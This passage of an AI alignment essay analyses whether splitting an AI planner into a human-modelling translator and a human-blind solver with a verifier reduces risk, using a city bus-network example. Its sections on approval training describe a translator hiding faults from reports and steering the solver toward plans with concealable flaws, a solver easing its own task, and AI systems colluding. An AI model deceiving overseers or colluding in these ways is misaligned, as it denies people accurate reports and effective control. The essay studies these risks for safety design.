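| Manipulation | Has both the knowledge of people and the powerful search | The translator has the knowledge and the solver has the search | Moves | Falls only if the translator gains nothing from approval and can't have the solver search for reports |
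| Threats | Knows what people fear and may be able to act on a threat | The translator knows what people fear but can't adopt a plan | Falls | People approve every plan, and the specification doesn't list their fears |
| Simulated minds | May simulate residents for every plan it considers | The translator may simulate them for a few drafts | Falls | The solver can't use the translator's human model in its search |
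| Unexpected agents | May arise from predicting people | May arise in either component or from their connection | Moves and may grow | Depends on how developers train and connect the two |
| Mistranslation | Can return to the request while it works | The solver never sees the request | Grows | Smaller if people review example cases |
| Misplaced trust | People may trust a fluent report | People may also trust the report because the plan has a sound proof | Grows | Smaller if people know what the proof covers |

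The largest reduction could be in the number of simulated minds. An integrated system that compared a million networks and simulated 100 residents' reactions to each would run 100 million simulations. A translator that simulated the same residents' reactions to ten drafts of a report would run 1,000. But if the solver could use the translator to score every network, the total would return to 100 million.

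How much the separation helps audits depends on what the council reads. In the earlier example, modeling approval cut the chance that an approved design was good from 50% to 11%. A human-blind solver keeps that chance at 50% only if the council judges the network itself, perhaps from a timetable printed by ordinary software. If the council reads only the translator's report, and the report makes 80% of bad designs look good, the chance is 11% again.

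The separation protects less against wrongly encoded values as specifications improve and reveal more about people. Firm requirements still limit the damage. For example, even if the objective had the wrong sign, the verifier would reject any network that broke the rule about reaching the hospital.

Removing human models from the solver can't do much to reduce the risk of unexpected agents, since Kumar and Garrabrant thought human modeling raises that risk only slightly. It might even increase the risk, because a solver that gets no feedback on its reasoning could develop such agents.

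### Mistranslation and misplaced trust

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of mathematical problems in a form that computers can check, calls an unfaithful formal statement a *misformalization*. It distinguishes three levels: the original wording was accurate and explicit but the translation was wrong, the wording was accurate but lacked detail, or the wording didn't express what its writer intended. "Two buses an hour" lacked detail because the council hadn't mentioned evenings. A council that asked for frequent buses when it wanted access to the hospital would have used the wrong wording.

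An integrated system would face the same vague requests, but it could notice a problem while working on the design. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) describes something similar in mathematics. While helping to formalize a research paper, its system, which combines a general coding agent with Lean, sometimes recognized that a formal statement was false and revised it. The paper says earlier provers could not do this. An integrated bus planner might likewise realize that a shuttle that never leaves its district is useless. A human-blind solver would miss this because it has no information about what people use buses for.

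However, a solver that can revise its own task can also make that task easier. In a separated design, it would be safer for the solver to report a problem with the specification and let people decide what to change.

A vague request can lead to a correct proof of the wrong thing. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the AI system Aristotle proved one version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the problem's wording was vague, so it wasn't clear that Erdős meant that version. Two days after this result was announced, Aristotle produced a formal proof based on a response from GPT-5.2 Pro, and people then considered the problem fully resolved. Mathematicians noticed the ambiguity because they knew the subject, but a council might not notice a similar ambiguity in its own request until the buses were running.

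A capable translator should still mistranslate less often than a weak one, and perhaps less often than people. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming tasks with specifications written by people. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of these specifications, and the benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. The three agents tested wrote arguably valid specifications for 87% to 98.8% of the tasks, but these figures rely on the agents' own judgment, and the researchers systematically inspected only the best agent's work.

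Even the best agent often chose a valid reading of a task that differed from the benchmark's. The team therefore asked it to list all the reasonable readings, up to four. In 24 tasks, the reference specification was sound but the agent's previous attempt had failed to match it. The agent's list included a match for only nine of these. So a council that picks from a short list of readings may not find the one it meant.

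Misplaced trust arises because a proof covers less than the report that comes with it. *FaithSieve* (2026), which uses Lean to evaluate written mathematical arguments, points out that a strong prover can prove the overall claim directly and miss an error in the written argument for it. The formal result is strong evidence for a written step only if it proves a faithful translation of that step. Similarly, a proof that every stop averages two buses an hour doesn't support a sentence in the report about residents getting home at night.

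A proof can leave a council worse off if it makes the members less careful. Suppose that out of 100 plans, eight contain a solver's mistake and another twelve contain a mistranslation. If the council notices half of each kind, it adopts ten bad plans. A verifier removes the solver's eight mistakes, so a council that stays equally careful adopts only six. But if the council trusts the proof so much that it notices only one mistranslation in ten, it adopts about eleven. With these numbers, the proof does more harm than good if the council notices fewer than one mistranslation in six.

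For this reason, people should be told what proofs cover, but proofs are still worth having. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind study of AI-written answers to Erdős problems, in which only 6.5% of 200 graded solutions were "meaningfully correct". Without a reliable check, people would have to find the few good answers among many bad ones.

### When is the pair safer overall?

Some dangers fall and others grow, so the comparison depends on the total. Write *R*ₜ for the expected harm from the translator's own failures, *R*ₛ for harm from the solver's, and *R*ₓ for harm that arises only because the two work together. Write *R*₁ for the expected harm from an integrated system. The separation pays if:

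*R*ₜ + *R*ₛ + *R*ₓ < *R*₁

The following example, whose figures are only illustrative, shows how this could go either way. Harm is the number of bad bus networks that councils adopt per 1,000 requests, and the integrated system leads to 100.

In the first case, a weak translator can only choose from interpretations that specialists wrote. It reports in a fixed format and sends the solver one specification per request. It misreads 80 requests, and example cases expose 60 of these mistakes, leaving 20. In another 80 cases, the network has a fault that the report should mention, but the fixed format omits eight of them (10%). Fifteen more networks have faults that nobody thought to look for. The translator has little chance to steer the solver, so steering adds only two more cases.

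In the second case, developers train a highly capable translator on approval and let it query the solver freely. It misreads only 20 requests, and example cases expose 15 of these mistakes. But if it omits 69% of the reportable faults, the same as the share of misleading reports in the earlier approval-training calculation, 55 bad networks get through. It also learns to ask the solver for networks whose faults are easy to hide, which adds another 25 bad networks.

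| Source of bad networks | Part of the total | Weak, restricted translator | Capable translator trained on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread requests | *R*ₜ | 20 | 5 |
| Faults left out of reports | *R*ₜ | 8 | 55 |
| Faults nobody looked for | *R*ₛ | 15 | 15 |
| Searches the translator steers | *R*ₓ | 2 | 25 |
| Total | | 45 | 100 |

The first pair causes less than half as much harm as the integrated system, but the second pair is no better than the integrated system. The first translator is safer despite being weak, which makes it misread four times as many requests. A capable translator with the same restrictions and no approval training would lower the total to 30, but restricting its queries while still training it on approval would lower the total only to 77.

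A fair comparison would also apply the same precautions to the integrated system. Its developers could stop training it on approval, show people example cases and make it report in a fixed format. If these changes reduced its total from 100 to 40, it would be safer than the first pair. The separation itself helps only through protections that an integrated system can't have, such as a search without knowledge of people and an interface where developers can log and limit every query.

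Counting networks also ignores how much damage each failure does. If one network in the thousand did as much damage as a thousand ordinary bad ones, it would outweigh everything else in the table. Taking severity into account favors the separation, because Kumar and Garrabrant expect the worst outcomes to depend on information about people, and a faulty human-blind solver has little such information.

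### Soares's objection

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that dividing a system can avoid what he sees as the hardest part of making AI safe. He is concerned that an AI's abilities may suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behavior does not. He addresses an imaginary version of Drexler and warns that he may be misrepresenting the real one. If developers split an AI into services, Soares expects that either the services will lack the core of intelligence and be too weak to matter, or one of them will have enough general intelligence to contain "a whole alignment problem (hard parts and all)". He also expects undivided systems to become powerful and cause a catastrophe before people with divided systems could prevent it.

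Dalrymple anticipated this objection in the comments under his open agency architecture. He agreed that one component, the planner, would have "enough AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Developers would direct it with formal specifications and check its plans against them. He also accepted that if the central problem is to build a system humanity would be happy to obey forever, his design avoids it rather than solving it. He called the design a compromise in case powerful AI arrives before researchers have the theory to solve that problem.

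A commenter thought the central problem came earlier, when AI builds the world model in Dalrymple's design. To do anything impressive, the commenter said, an AI has to gain understanding that people lack, without killing them, and it would do so at this step. Dalrymple replied that this step would mostly organize existing science. He thought engineering was what needed ingenuity far beyond the human level, and the planning component would do that work, with a verifier able to check the results. He conceded that people would find it hard to write the world model without help.

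Dalrymple's answer is convincing for the solver when the specification is complete, as it was for the Riemann hypothesis. He also favors search methods in which AI suggestions can speed up the search but can't make its answer wrong. With such a method, developers could require the solver to return the network with the provably lowest total wait. The solver then couldn't choose, from many acceptable networks, one with a fault that people would overlook. But this wouldn't help if the specification allowed the shuttle and the shuttle lowered the total wait.

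Soares's answer gives the translator much less support. In the same essay, he argues that a truthful AI would be harder to build than one that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamonds. A diamond is a particular arrangement of carbon atoms, whereas truthfulness depends on what the operators believe and on what an AI can honestly leave out. A report that omits the shuttle poses the same difficulty, and no verifier can resolve it.

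How serious this is depends on how capable the translator has to be. Understanding a council's request takes about the ability of a good city planner, and the solver can supply the superhuman engineering. If the translator can stay near human level, its alignment problem is smaller than the one that worries Soares. But if the solver's plans become too complicated for any person to have designed, explaining them may require more than human ability.

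The worry that divided systems will be too weak looks less serious. Drexler had not assumed weak components, and a commenter in Dalrymple's thread repeated the point. On this account, the separation works because collusion among even superintelligent systems is fragile under conditions that developers can easily create. Dalrymple found this convincing for large, carefully designed groups of AI systems. But he thought collusion in an unconstrained game between two systems would probably become almost certain as they approached superintelligence. A translator and a solver are only two systems, so their safety would depend on tight limits on what they can exchange. Several independent translators and solvers would probably be safer than one of each.

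### Will developers keep the roles apart?

People may prefer one system that both understands them and solves their problem. Such a system could ask the council a question halfway through the design, and nobody would need to maintain a formal language between two components. Mathematics provides the best evidence on what developers choose, because a formal language that works well already exists there.

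In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Human experts translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean and the proofs back out of them. The computation took two to three days. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a year later a single Gemini model read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour time limit. It scored 35 points out of 42, compared with 28 for the earlier systems. Google planned to offer a version of the model to subscribers while continuing to work on its formal systems.

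OpenAI made a similar choice. The contest's organizers invited the company to enter a Lean version, but it declined because it was focusing on general reasoning in ordinary language, according to a statement by OpenAI's Noam Brown quoted by the blogger Simon Willison.

General models have also become strong at formal proofs. Liu and colleagues built a system that used Claude Opus 4.5 without extra training and solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, matching a specialized commercial system. It relied heavily on ordinary language. It solved eleven problems with a tool that drafted informal proofs, but only four without it. It solved the last one by handing a difficult step to a separate agent. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) also solved all 12 without specialized training. These results show that a prover benefits from reasoning in words, but the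 words were about mathematics, so the results don't show that it benefits from knowing about people.

*MathAdv* (2026), by contrast, favors specialized models. On its problems, special training raised one prover's success rate from 1.25% to 11.25%, and adding a search raised it to 16.56%, while general models such as GPT-5.4 achieved only modest accuracy. The conflicting results may come partly from how researchers use the models. Sosso and colleagues let general models try their proofs in Lean repeatedly, and in their preliminary tests an agent based on Claude did best, with Aristotle close behind. Specialized models that write a whole proof at once did much worse. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) also notes that specialized models can quickly become outdated because new versions of Lean appear so often.

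*OpenProver* (2026) reports that translating a proof into a formal language is often harder than finding an informal proof, though it predicts that the gap will shrink as libraries of proven results grow. A developer who only wants an answer therefore has a reason to skip the translation.

Developers do keep the checker separate. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved problems, counts an answer only if separate software accepts its formal proof. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an internal general model, along with Lean versions of many of the proofs. Some research systems divide the work further. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses one component to translate a problem into Lean, another to compare the translation with the original, and a third to prove it. This division is meant to produce correct answers, not to keep information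 about people from the prover.

Drexler expects organizations to want planning, decisions and auditing kept separate in large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. He argues that merging them into one opaque process would harm these projects, which need several kinds of skill and clear accountability. A city council has similar reasons to want someone other than the designer to audit a bus network. But it could get a separate audit by buying one general system and adding a verifier, without using a human-blind solver.

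Competition therefore seems likely to preserve the checker, but not to keep information about people out of the solver. Buyers can see whether a plan comes with a valid proof, but not what information about people the solver had when it searched for the plan. Unless cities or regulators require developers to document how they trained the solver, a developer who pays extra to exclude that information will gain little from doing so.
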